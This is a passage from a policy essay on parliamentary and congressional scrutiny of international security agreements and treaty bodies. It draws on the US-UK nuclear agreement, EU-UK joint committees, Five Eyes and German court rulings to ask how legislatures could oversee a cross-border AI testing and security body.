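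Under the 1958 agreement, the United States and the United Kingdom exchange secret information, materials and equipment for nuclear weapons and naval reactors, but not complete weapons. It is the United States' most comprehensive agreement of its kind, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). Much of the scientific work takes place in joint working groups on subjects such as warhead physics, nuclear materials and computing. Congress approved the general framework, and officials set up the groups under it.

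The groups let a second set of scientists challenge the work of the first, which an AI security body might also want. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a British defence official, pointed out that this helps because few people are qualified to work on nuclear weapons (evidence in the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024)). Engineers who test the most dangerous abilities of unreleased AI models could similarly struggle to find colleagues with permission to check their work.

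When the governments amend the agreement, Congress has 30 days of continuous session for consultation with its committees and another 60 in which it can pass a joint resolution of disapproval. Parliament has its usual 21 sitting days. Lord Goldsmith, the chair of the Lords International Agreements Committee, contrasted the two procedures in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024) and found the British one inadequate. Congress has more time, but the president can veto a resolution of disapproval, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

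### What Parliament lost with the expiry date

Article III bis was the only part of the 1958 agreement with an expiry date. The governments added it in 1959 to cover transfers of enriched uranium, other nuclear materials and non-nuclear parts of weapons, and had to renew it every five to ten years. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) shows that in July 2024 they agreed to remove the expiry date by deleting the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout the article. The change took effect that November.

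The British defence minister Lord Coaker told the Lords that there was no operational need for renewals of the 1958 agreement and that removing them reflected the trust between Britain and the United States (Hansard, *UK-US Co-operation on Using Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence*, 2024). Beyond Nuclear International's *Poodles and puppet masters* (2024) reports that David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group critical of nuclear weapons, saw the change as an attempt to put the agreement "beyond democratic accountability in perpetuity".

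Cullen's charge is too strong, partly because Parliament had made little use of the renewals. According to Goldsmith, the amendments of 1994, 2004 and 2014 received neither a parliamentary debate nor a select committee report. Parliament gave more attention to the 2024 amendment, which would end the renewals. The government laid it before Parliament on 26 July, just before the summer recess. The Lords committee took evidence from officials on 8 October, reported a week later and held its debate on 23 October, the day the objection period ended, according to the timeline in UK Parliament's *Amendment, done at Washington on 25 July 2024, to the Agreement* (2024). The committee had no time to hear from a minister or outside experts.

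Pitt-Rashid had called parts of the amendment "housekeeping". Under questioning, he withdrew "housekeeping" and conceded that the amendment removed a "procedural opportunity". The second description seems fair. Parliament had little power over a renewal, but every ten years or so ministers had to bring the agreement back and explain why it should continue. Congress lost the same regular opportunity, although it still votes every year on money for American nuclear weapons.

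Each government also gave up the freedom to end the permission for transfers by refusing to renew it when it expired. The agreement now ends only if both consent, except for information sharing, which either can end on a year's notice. The practical difference may be small, because the governments still have to agree on the terms of particular transfers.

Parliament will not necessarily get to consider every future amendment. In the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, the government promised to follow the 2010 Act for any amendment "which requires ratification", but said the two governments would decide how each one takes effect. An amendment that took effect on signature would avoid the 21-day period.

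The Lords committee accepted the permanent agreement but asked for a report to Parliament every ten years. Lord Hannay, one of its members, granted that ten years was a long way off but said that "infinity is a bit longer". Coaker was content "in principle" to explore how to meet the request, but did not commit to meeting it. A regular report would restore most of what Parliament lost, provided that Parliament debated it.

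### Does early approval make cooperation last?

The argument for early approval goes like this:

1. International cooperation on a dangerous technology depends partly on laws and money that legislatures control.
2. A legislature that doesn't know about a commitment may pass a law that breaks it, without meaning to.
3. A legislature that has approved a commitment is more likely to protect it when it writes later laws.
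4. So early approval makes cooperation more durable.

American law controlled how much Britain could learn after 1946. The best evidence that Congress broke the wartime commitment by accident is McMahon's reported remark to Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if he had known of the Quebec Agreement. Churchill repeated this to the Commons in 1954, but McMahon had died by then, and McMahon may have said it only to be polite to a guest.

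The dates are a problem for this explanation. Truman's administration refused to give Britain plant designs in the spring of 1946, months before the Act passed, although it knew about the Quebec Agreement. Arneson gives several reasons for the refusal. The American members of the committee worried about building plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. They also thought that the UN Charter would require them to register a new agreement, and that publicity could harm the UN talks on controlling atomic energy. The Quebec Agreement had also been about winning the war, which was over.

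A spy scandal also made Congress more cautious. In early 1946 the public learned that Soviet agents had obtained atomic secrets in Canada, and British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the project there. Congress might therefore have passed much the same law even if it had been fully informed.

Congress's ignorance of the commitment therefore explains why the break lasted better than why it began. Truman could have reversed his own refusal by telegram, but the Act bound both him and Eisenhower. Years later, Arneson still named it as the main obstacle to exchanging more information. If members of Congress had known of the commitment, they might have written an exception for wartime partners.

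Congress might also have rejected the consent clause if Roosevelt had asked for its approval in 1943, leaving Britain without it. Congressional leaders wanted to get rid of the clause when they finally learned about it. Legislative approval can make commitments look durable partly because legislatures reject the ones they would later have broken.

The 1958 agreement may also have lasted for other reasons. Britain had its own hydrogen bomb and could share what it knew, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. Secret cooperation can be durable. Neither legislature voted on the UKUSA intelligence agreement of 1946, yet it has lasted for eighty years, perhaps because neither passed a law that conflicted with it.

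The argument is therefore strongest in fields where legislatures are likely to write new laws, as they are with AI. Suppose that, after a serious theft, Congress banned companies and officials from sharing details of frontier models with foreigners. If members didn't know what the American testing institute exchanged with its British counterpart, they could stop that work by accident. Telling the relevant committees in advance would prevent most such accidents. A vote would add some political commitment, but we can't tell how much from the nuclear case, because Congress both knew about the 1958 agreement and approved it, so the two effects can't be separated.

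### How AI differs from nuclear material

Governments controlled the wartime bomb project, so the Combined Policy Committee could allocate uranium and industrial plant between countries. An AI body would depend on private companies, and perhaps on laws to compel them to cooperate. Legislative support would therefore matter more than it did in 1943, when the executive branches already controlled most of what they had promised to share.

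AI also changes much faster. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, Britain and the United States have amended the 1958 agreement ten times in 66 years, about once every six or seven years. That pace would be too slow for the technical details of an AI agreement, which legislatures would do better to leave to officials. A review every ten years would also be much too slow, and every two years might be more sensible.

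Anyone who has an AI model's files can easily copy them and hide the copies, whereas officials can weigh uranium and sometimes get it back. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because nuclear cooperation also involved knowledge, which Britain could keep after the exchanges stopped. AI security bodies would mostly share knowledge too, such as test results and methods of attack. A legislature that objected after the first exchange could stop further ones, but it couldn't take back what the other government had already learned.

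## Decisions a body takes after it is founded

When a legislature approves a founding treaty, it can't see the decisions that the new body will take later. Amendments to the 1958 nuclear agreement went back to Congress and Parliament, but many other treaties let a council or committee make changes itself, and those changes seldom need the same approval as the treaty. The House of Lords European Union Committee's *Scrutiny of international agreements* warns that such decisions can limit what Parliament can later legislate, even if the treaty required no change in the law at first.

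### What a body can decide

Members are free to ignore a recommendation, but it can acquire legal force if a law refers to it. For example, the International Organisation of Vine and Wine recommends methods for analysing wine, and EU wine law incorporated them. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2014), the Court of Justice of the EU held that these recommendations had legal effects, although the EU was not a member of the organisation. The legal scholar Mendes (2017) counts guidelines, best practices and standards among the decisions of treaty committees. A recommended test for AI models could also acquire legal force if a law referred to it.

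A technical update keeps an existing rule working when the facts change. Some British shipping law refers to the latest versions of the conventions on safety at sea and pollution from ships, so changes to them take effect automatically. Holger Hestermeyer, a professor of international law, gave this example in the House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), and thought Parliament might have little interest in such updates.

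A binding decision can give members a duty they didn't have before. In February 2026, for example, the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, made up of British and EU representatives, extended an EU regulation on mobile machinery to Northern Ireland (*Decision No.1/2026 of the Joint Committee*, 2026).

A body's mandate can also change gradually, without any single decision that clearly changes it. NATO's members founded it in 1949 to defend one another. By the end of the 1990s it was also running military operations in the Balkans, though its members had not amended its founding treaty to allow this.

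### What the law requires

#### The United Kingdom

The 2010 Act gives Parliament 21 sitting days to object to a treaty. It doesn't count a "regulation, rule, measure, decision or similar instrument" made under a treaty as a treaty, unless it amends or replaces the original treaty. The official notes on the Act, *Section 25*, confirm that amendments count as treaties.

The exception has less effect than it seems to, because the 21 days apply only to treaties that need ratification. An amendment that a joint committee makes by its own decision does not need ratification. Hestermeyer told the Lords that the government had read the Act this way in 2025. Parliament would still have to change domestic law if the decision required it, but by then Britain would already have an obligation to the other members.

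#### The European Union

Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the EU decides its position when a body created by an international agreement is about to adopt an act with legal effects. The Commission usually proposes the position and the Council adopts it. Under the rule for the Brexit withdrawal agreement, which EU Monitor reproduces, the Commission then presents that position in the joint bodies. The European Parliament has a right to be informed, but the Council doesn't need its consent.

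The article excludes acts that supplement or amend the agreement's institutional framework. The Council might therefore need Parliament's consent to give a body a new decision-making organ, yet it could settle the EU's position on that body's rules without consent, even if they affected every AI company in Europe.

#### The United States

The main American case concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing and using it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed on at their meetings. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for 2005, including up to 7,659 tons of new production, and said that members should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency then permitted the full 7,659 tons of new production. The Natural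 Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because the agency hadn't reduced that figure by the amount already in stock.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the group in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), holding that the parties' later decisions were not "law" that it could enforce. If they were, the judges reasoned, Congress would either have delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the Senate. If the United States signed a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and the members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the judges argued, nobody would think that American law had changed.

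Congress can accept later decisions in advance by statute. It did this for the Protocol's "adjustments", which change the timetable for phasing out chemicals, but both sides in the case agreed that the decisions on methyl bromide were not adjustments. Harry Edwards, one of the three judges, said the ruling didn't settle how courts should treat the judgment of an international tribunal or a decision that interprets an ambiguous treaty term.

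The court described the decisions as political commitments. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned that description. The doubt seems fair, because a government can owe other states a duty that its own courts won't enforce. Without the parties' decision, the treaty would have banned all 7,659 tons, so the decision changed what the United States was allowed to do under international law.

#### Germany

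In April 1999 NATO's leaders approved a Strategic Concept that provided for "crisis response operations", military missions that don't depend on an attack on a member. The German government agreed to it without asking the Bundestag to pass a statute. The parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing opposition party, took the government to court.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) accepted that these operations were an important expansion of NATO's tasks, but it ruled that the government could agree to develop the alliance without a new vote. It set three limits:

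1. The development must not amend the treaty. The Bundestag has to approve a change if the members intend to amend the treaty, or if the new text is clearly inconsistent with it.
2. The government must stay within the programme that the legislature accepted when it consented to the treaty. A breach of individual provisions isn't enough for the court to intervene. The change has to infringe the treaty's "essential structural decisions".
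3. The alliance must continue to serve the preservation of peace, the purpose for which the constitution lets Germany join systems of collective security.

These limits leave a government a lot of room to act. The judges admitted that a treaty's content could change gradually, but thought the Bundestag had other ways to protect itself. It could question ministers, refuse funding, vote on new members and on every deployment of German troops, and sue if the government went too far. In a later case about NATO's mission in Afghanistan, the Federal Constitutional Court (2007) again found no violation.

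Sauer (2002), in *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, thought the court had missed a chance to strengthen parliament's role in foreign affairs. Another comment on the ruling, *Quo vadis democratic control*, gives a reason to doubt how well the remaining controls work. Less than a week before the judgment, the chancellor had tied a vote on sending troops to fight terrorism to a vote of confidence in himself, which denied the Bundestag a serious debate.

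An AI body would probably face even weaker controls. It would deploy no troops, so the Bundestag would lack what was probably its strongest protection in the NATO case.

### The EU–UK joint bodies at work

Britain and the EU manage their relations after Brexit through two main bodies. The Joint Committee oversees the withdrawal agreement, and the Partnership Council oversees the trade and cooperation agreement and can amend parts of it. A British minister and a European commissioner co-chair each body, and both sides must agree to any decision. The agreements had 32 committees and working groups in 2021, including these two, according to a Lords debate in Hansard.

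The Joint Committee has been considering whether to apply part of the EU's AI Act in Northern Ireland. Under the Windsor Framework, which is part of the withdrawal agreement, many EU rules on goods still apply there. If the EU passes a new law in this field, the Joint Committee can add it to the list. For the AI Act, the procedure works like this:

1. The EU settles its position. In April 2025 it published the Council's decision together with a draft for the Joint Committee to adopt. The draft in EUR-Lex (2025) covers the conditions for putting AI products on the market and would take effect the day after its adoption.
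2. Officials from both sides discuss the law in a specialised committee. The agenda for their meeting of 7 May 2026 appeared only the day before, as the UK government's *Specialised Committee on the implementation of the Windsor Framework* (2026) shows. At the meeting they concluded their exchange of views and said they would report to the Joint Committee, according to the UK government's *Joint statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026).
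3. The British minister checks whether the law allows him to agree. In March 2026, in answer to a question published as *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that the Act would apply only after an agreement in the Joint Committee and subject to safeguards in British law. Normally, the Northern Ireland Assembly has to support the new law with votes from both unionists and nationalists, but there are exceptions, for instance if the law wouldn't create a new regulatory border within the United Kingdom.
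4. The two sides adopt the decision in the Joint Committee, and it binds them both.

The Assembly also has a Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee, which has a statutory duty to examine such laws, according to the committee's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Published EU Acts* (2026), the committee learned on 30 July 2026 about one article of an EU law simplifying the AI rules. It decided a week later to hold an inquiry.

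#### What Westminster sees

The Westminster Parliament relies mostly on promises. Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *EU-related scrutiny arrangements*, a letter from the responsible minister, promised two Lords committees:

| Time | What the Lords committees receive |
|---|---|
| When the EU proposes a position | A memorandum from the government, before the meeting if possible |
| Before a meeting of either main body | A letter from the minister and a briefing for committee staff |
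| Before a specialised committee meets | The provisional agenda, sometimes in confidence |
| After a meeting of either main body | Another letter from the minister |
| Once a year | An appearance by the minister |

The minister would try to send the first letter seven days before a Partnership Council meeting. If the EU wants to apply a new law in Northern Ireland, the committees also get a memorandum about it. The memorandum can't contain anything that might reveal Britain's negotiating position, so peers may be able to read the EU's published position in more detail than their own government's.

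MPs get less. The Commons European Scrutiny Committee, which used to do much of this work, no longer exists, though the minister copies some letters to other Commons committees. UK Parliament's *Revised EU Scrutiny Arrangements* explains that during Britain's EU membership, ministers normally couldn't agree to an EU law until that committee had considered it. No such general rule applies to the joint bodies.

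Information can also reach parliament too late to be of use. The Partnership Council agreed in December 2023 to delay stricter trade rules for electric cars. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's memorandum on the EU's proposed position, *Explanatory memorandum on a UK/EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement governance document* (2024), is dated 15 January, more than three weeks later. Thomas-Symonds (2026) promptly reported the decision on machinery in *UK-EU Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee and Trade and Cooperation Agreement Partnership Council* after the Joint Committee's meeting of 2 February 2026, but the committee had already adopted it.

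A joint body can even remove an end date that a legislature accepted. Parliament approved the UK/EU trade agreement in 2020 with an energy chapter that was due to expire in 2026. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum on a UK/EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement governance document* records that the Partnership Council extended the chapter on 19 June 2025. The agreement allowed this, and the extension was probably sensible, but the chapter never came back to Parliament for a decision.

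#### Other countries' practice

In Norway, Iceland and Switzerland, by contrast, parliament has to approve at least some joint committee decisions, because the law there usually treats these decisions as treaties. Matthew England of the Hansard Society, a British research group, said in evidence to the House of Lords European Affairs Committee that the responsible committees in Norway and Iceland nearly always meet in the few days before the joint committee does.

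England identified three points at which a parliament could veto a decision. It could require ministers to get its approval before they agree to the decision, stop the decision from taking effect until it has voted, or reject the regulations that carry it out. With the last option, Britain could already be breaking an international obligation when Parliament voted. His colleague Ruth Fox said that no other country with such an arrangement had used its veto. She still thought a veto could be useful, because ministers could tell the other side that Parliament wouldn't accept a proposal.

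The issue will soon matter more in Britain. The UK Parliament's *European Partnership Bill* (2026), which reached the Commons in late November, would let ministers implement EU laws under planned agreements on food safety and emissions trading. Those agreements would first have to go through the procedure in the 2010 Act, but the joint committee decisions that later add new EU laws would not. The House of Lords European Affairs Committee expects the new arrangements to require more scrutiny from Parliament (*Dynamic alignment*, 2026).

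### How test methods could become a limit on models

The same process could give an AI body a power that no legislature had knowingly approved. Suppose Britain, the United States, Germany and the EU join a treaty that creates a Model Testing Council. Its members share methods for testing frontier models, and the council may take decisions "to make results comparable". Over the next few years, it takes these steps:

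1. It recommends a test of cyberattack ability in which a model tries to break into 100 simulated company networks.
2. It replaces 30 of the networks because newer models have seen them in training.
3. It defines any model that can break into 60 of the networks without human help as "level 3".
4. It recommends that members restrict level 3 models to vetted users.
5. It decides that members must impose this restriction.
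6. It lowers the threshold for level 3 from 60 networks to 40.

No new legislative approval would be necessary for the first four steps in any of the four legal systems. In the EU, the Council might have to adopt a position on the test or the definition of level 3 if EU law referred to them, as it did to the wine organisation's methods. The answers differ for the last two:

| | Making the restriction compulsory | Lowering the threshold to 40 |
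|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No vote if the council acts by decision; 21 days to object if members sign an amendment that needs ratification | None |
| European Union | Probably the European Parliament's consent, because the treaty gave the council no such power | A position adopted by the Council of the EU |
| United States | Depends on how the president chooses to approve the new commitment; a court would need a statute to enforce it against companies | None, but courts would enforce the new figure only if a statute covered later changes |
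| Germany | Probably a vote in the Bundestag, because a duty to restrict models is inconsistent with a treaty about sharing methods | None, once the Bundestag has approved the power |

The answers for the EU and Germany are less certain than they appear in the table. The council could argue that results aren't comparable unless members act on them in the same way. This is a poor argument, but a government that wanted to avoid a vote might accept it. The German court would intervene only if the inconsistency with the treaty was clear. The court also developed its limits for a military alliance. The first two ought to apply to other treaties, but the third might not apply to a testing body.

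Each of the four members would probably also need legislation to make companies obey the restriction, unless a regulator could already impose it. Legislators would then get a vote, but only on how to carry out the commitment, and refusing could put their country or the EU in breach.

With the last step, a company whose model breaks into 45 networks could go overnight from selling it freely to selling it only to vetted users, even though the step changes only one number and looks like a technical update. A legislature that wanted to influence the threshold would do best to ask about it when the engineers first defined level 3. The definition would have no legal consequences at that stage, so ministers would have no duty to tell anyone about it.

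The founders could also give the council, from the start, the power to set compulsory thresholds. The legislatures would then know what they were approving, but the council could take the last two steps without asking them again. The lawyers who draft the treaty therefore largely decide when the legislatures vote.

If the members had founded the council by memorandum, as they would probably prefer today, hardly any of these rules would apply. The council could still take the first four steps in the same way. A national regulator with existing powers over AI companies could then adopt the level 3 threshold on its own, and the companies would have to obey a figure that came from a memorandum with no legal force.

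## Classified information and the work of parliamentary committees

Legislatures that monitor a security body after its founding usually do so through a committee, which can question ministers, request papers and publish its findings. On AI security, a committee will often need information that its own government has classified or that a foreign government has supplied. A government can choose to show a committee its own secrets, but it has usually promised not to share foreign ones without permission.

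### Originator control

Under originator control, the state that supplies secret information decides who else may see it. Suppose Maren's testing institute finds a set of prompts that makes a popular AI model good at attacking hospital networks, and sends the prompts to Tolva. Tolva may use them to protect its hospitals, but it may not publish them or pass them to another country unless Maren agrees. Without this rule, Maren would have to trust everyone with whom Tolva chose to share the prompts, and would probably send less next time.

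The rule is hard to apply when Tolva's parliament asks questions. After an attack on a hospital, a committee might ask whether the government had received a warning and how it responded. The prompts clearly belong to Maren, and information about what Tolva's officials did with them belongs to Tolva. The date of the warning, or even its existence, could belong to either. Officials who handled the warning badly would have an incentive to say that this information belonged to Maren.

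Intelligence services often call this the third party rule. The name leaves open whether a country's own parliament is a third party.

### The German ruling of 2016

The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, worked with the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, to search data from an internet hub. The NSA supplied the search terms, called selectors, which included email addresses and telephone numbers. In the summer of 2013 the press reported that this work had affected EU offices and people whom the German constitution protects. The Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014, which asked for the lists of selectors. The government sought American consent to release them, did not get it, and refused the request in June 2015.

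The government proposed instead that an independent expert read the lists and report to the committee. The committee accepted and drew up a questionnaire for the expert. In the report, the expert described the types of selector, counted those that the BND had rejected, and sorted the targets into categories, such as German embassies, EU institutions and members of European governments, but didn't name the targets. Two opposition groups, Die Linke and the Greens, went to court to get the lists.

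They lost. The reasoning in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016) goes roughly like this:

1. The committee's right to evidence covers the lists, and the expert's report did not satisfy that right.
2. A promise to another state cannot directly limit the right, because the right comes from the constitution and international agreements rank below it.
3. The constitution also protects the government's ability to do its own work. That work includes cooperating with foreign services, which depends on confidentiality.
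4. The state that supplied the information decides who counts as a third party, and the United States had said that the committee was one.
5. The government reasonably expected that handing over the lists would damage the cooperation. Judges examine such forecasts only lightly, because they are political assessments of foreign relations.
6. The committee had already learned a good deal by other means, and the names of the targets were "more a matter of general and political interest". The government's interest in secrecy therefore outweighed the committee's interest in the lists.

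The government didn't have to show that the damage would last. Even a temporary drop in American help would probably leave an intolerable gap in security, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the ruling, *In the particular case of NSA selector lists* (2016).

#### Can a government escape scrutiny by agreement?

The second and fifth steps are in tension, because an agreement with another state can't itself limit parliament's rights, but the harm from breaking it can. A government could therefore promise a partner secrecy and later truthfully tell its parliament that breaking the promise would be dangerous. Anna Biselli of Netzpolitik, a German digital rights news site, called the ruling a blow to "the entire parliamentary monitoring of secret services", as quoted in Intel Today's *Germany Constitutional Court Rejects Disclosure of NSA Spy Targets* (2016).

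The judges accepted part of this criticism. They wrote that international cooperation partly separates the gathering of intelligence from democratic responsibility, because foreign agencies make some of the important decisions. But they rejected the argument that a government should renegotiate or end cooperation that can't coexist with oversight, because Germany might then lose essential knowledge about terrorism and other threats for a long time.

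The promise of secrecy does not have to be legally binding. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that intelligence services sometimes cooperate through non-binding memoranda, and that nobody enforces the third party rule by legal means. Services follow it because they want their partners to keep sharing information. So a memorandum that a legislature has never seen can keep information from that legislature about as well as a treaty could.

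The ruling still requires governments to make a reasonable effort to get the supplier's consent, explain a refusal in detail and inform the committee as precisely as they can by other means. A government that told a committee nothing would probably lose a similar case. The sixth step seems the weakest. The committee was investigating whether the BND had helped an ally spy on Germans and other Europeans, so it mattered a great deal who the targets were. The expert's categories helped, but the committee had to trust one person's sorting.

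In May 2020 the same court ruled on the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. It required independent legal oversight of the service and held that the third party rule must not obstruct that oversight. The government was to arrange its cooperation with foreign services accordingly. The ruling helps specialised overseers who check whether the BND obeys the law, but it did not give inquiry committees the same access, so members of parliament may still have to rely on what others tell them.

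### UKUSA and the Five Eyes

Britain and the United States signed the UKUSA agreement on 5 March 1946 without a vote in either legislature. The agreement shows how long a security arrangement can operate in secret. According to the encyclopedia article *Five Eyes*, it grew out of informal meetings between British and American codebreakers that began before the United States entered the Second World War. Australia, Canada and New Zealand are now also parties.

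The American and British sides agreed to exchange nearly everything they learned from foreign communications, along with many of their methods. They also agreed not to reveal the agreement's existence to any third party. The text defines third parties as everyone except the authorities and individuals of the United States, the British Empire and the dominions, so neither country's legislature was obviously a third party. The two governments still kept the text secret until June 2010, 64 years after they signed it.

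UKUSA meets most of the tests for a standing body, since it has no end date, a clear task, and staff who work together every day. Whether it meets the membership test is doubtful, because the British and American signals intelligence boards signed it, although they acted for their governments. Keeping the agreement secret was reasonable at first, because a state that knows its messages are being read will change its codes. By the 1990s, after newspapers and books had described the partnership at length, that argument justified secrecy about particular operations much more than secrecy about the founding text.

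AI security is becoming part of the wider Five Eyes partnership. Britain and Canada plan to share sensitive reporting through Five Eyes channels, and according to the Cabinet Office, the five countries jointly called in June 2026 for organisations to act on cyber risks from AI. Because the channels already exist, this part of the cooperation needs no new founding instrument for a legislature to examine.

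#### What human rights law requires

After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the scale of American and British surveillance in 2013, campaign groups and journalists took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v UK* (2021), the court's Grand Chamber found that Britain's system of bulk interception had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. It also found, by 12 votes to 5, that the rules for receiving intelligence from foreign services had not violated the right to privacy.

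The judges set out safeguards for both directions of sharing:

| | Asking for and receiving intercepted material | Sending it abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Accessible rules in domestic law | Domestic law must set out when a transfer may take place |
| Main danger | A service must not use a partner to get around its own country's law | The recipient must be able to store the material securely and restrict its onward disclosure |
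| Handling | The same kinds of safeguard on use, storage and deletion as for the state's own bulk interception | Extra protection for especially confidential material, such as journalists' |
| Supervision | Independent supervision and the possibility of review afterwards | Independent control |

The requirement for accessible rules had already led to a ruling against the British government. In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, ruled that the government's arrangements for receiving certain American material had been unlawful until it disclosed more about them during the case.

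These safeguards do fairly little to help a parliament follow AI security. The independent supervisor can be a judge or commissioner who never reports the details to a legislature. The safeguards also protect people's private communications, which test scores and lists of dangerous prompts normally don't contain.

#### The overseers' own council

The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council is a forum for the offices that supervise the Five Eyes agencies. Its members are inspectors general, commissioners and similar bodies, and no parliamentary committee belongs to it.

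The earlier charter of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2024) follows the wording of the 1946 agreement in several places, including the clause that lets a member leave when it considers "its interests best served by such action". The charter was not legally binding. It provided for an in-person meeting each year and a secure meeting every quarter, and allowed members to explore cooperation on reviews where the rules permitted. It also recognised that what the overseers could share might depend on agreements between the agencies they oversee. In principle, two agencies could therefore use their own agreement to keep a joint operation out of a joint review.

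The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council met in London in October 2025. It revised its charter and introduced a rotating secretariat, which had previously been in the office of an American inspector general. British and Australian overseers presented a case of interest to both, and members discussed the legal obstacles to sharing information. The council also held a session on AI, in which the Australian inspector-general described an inquiry into how Australia's agencies use it. Another session covered how Australia's signals intelligence agency decides whether to disclose a software vulnerability or keep it for its own use. That decision will come up more often as AI models get better at finding vulnerabilities.

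The council is useful because joint operations cross borders, while each overseer has powers only in its own country. Members can at least learn what to ask about at home. But the published summary of the London meeting lists the subjects discussed and gives no findings about joint operations, and the sessions on AI mostly concerned the agencies' own use of it. Because the council's members oversee intelligence agencies, their work does not cover testing institutes that belong to other parts of government. The next annual meeting is due in Wellington in December 2026.

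### British and American intelligence committees

Some parliamentary committees see classified information. Britain has one for both Houses, the Intelligence and Security Committee, and the United States has one in each chamber.

| | UK Intelligence and Security Committee | US Senate and House intelligence committees |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Justice and Security Act 2013, which strengthened an Act of 1994 | Resolutions of the two chambers in 1976 and 1977; the National Security Act obliges the executive to inform them |
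| Members | Nine, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints; they elect the chair | Members of each chamber, chosen by its party leaders |
| Access | Can require information from the agencies, but can normally look at current operations only if ministers agree | The executive must keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned activities |
| Who can withhold | A secretary of state | The president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders; agencies may also resist requests |
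| Money | Examines spending but doesn't approve it | Write the annual bill authorising intelligence spending |
| Publication | The prime minister sees reports first and can require cuts | A committee can vote to publish; if the president objects, the full chamber can decide |

The British Act writes originator control into law. A secretary of state can withhold "sensitive information" from the committee if national security requires it, and the definition includes anything from a foreign government that doesn't consent to its disclosure. The American statute, by contrast, provides that nothing in it allows the executive to refuse the committees information on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure. Presidents have still claimed some constitutional power to withhold information, but Congress has a stronger statutory claim than the British committee to see information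 shared by the other country.

In the German case, too, Congress probably had the best chance of any legislature of seeing the selectors. The lists were American, so no foreign government could object to their disclosure, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described the American committees' powers over intelligence sources and methods as far-reaching. But a Senate committee has little reason to ask whether the NSA wronged German or European politicians, and under originator control the legislature with the best access often has the least interest in investigating.

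Neither country's committees can publish as freely as they would like. The British committee sent its report on Russia to the prime minister in October 2019, and the public didn't see it until July 2020, after a general election. The Senate committee published a summary of its report on the CIA's torture of prisoners in December 2014, after months of argument with the executive about redactions. The full report of more than 6,000 pages is still secret.

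Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has also complained that its own governance, resources and remit have long been inadequate. In December 2025 it welcomed "first signs of action" on these problems in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025). An MP later asked whether the government would let the committee summon witnesses and punish intelligence officials who misled it. The minister Dan Jarvis began his reply, in *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), by pointing to the access that the 2013 Act was designed to provide.

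However, the committee can examine foreign partnerships as a subject. One of the reports it published between July 2023 and March 2025 was on the agencies' international partnerships. Ministers can keep a partner's documents from the committee, but it can still ask how the agencies choose partners and what rules they follow.

### Who can examine the AI Security Institute?

Some of the British AI Security Institute's most important work is likely to be secret. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute works with the national security community. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute's subjects include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

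That letter suggests ministers regarded the science committee as the one that monitors the institute. The committee can question the director and ministers about policy, staff and spending. But select committees, the ordinary committees that examine government departments, have no statutory right to classified information, and their members don't routinely receive it. A minister can offer a private briefing and choose what to include.

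Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee routinely see highly classified material. However, the committee's website does not list the institute among the bodies it oversees, which include MI5, MI6, GCHQ (the British signals intelligence agency) and the National Security Secretariat. The committee can examine what those bodies do with the institute, but its published remit gives it no general oversight of the institute itself.

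Suppose the Canadian institute sends Britain a secret method for getting a model to attack power stations, and the message arrives through GCHQ. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask GCHQ when the message came and where it went, although a minister could withhold the contents if Canada objected. The committee would have no clear right to make the British institute explain what it did next. The science committee could ask the institute, whose officials would probably decline to discuss the message or even confirm that it existed. Neither committee could be sure of getting a full account.

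Ministers could close this gap without new legislation. Under the 2013 Act, the prime minister and the Intelligence and Security Committee can sign a memorandum extending the committee's remit to other security work. Governments have been reluctant to do this. In 2021 ministers resisted giving the committee oversight of the unit that screens foreign investment for security risks, arguing that the Commons business committee was the right body. The argument has some merit, because a departmental committee knows the industry and a second committee might duplicate its work. It is less convincing for the institute's most sensitive tests, because a departmental committee may be unable to read about them.

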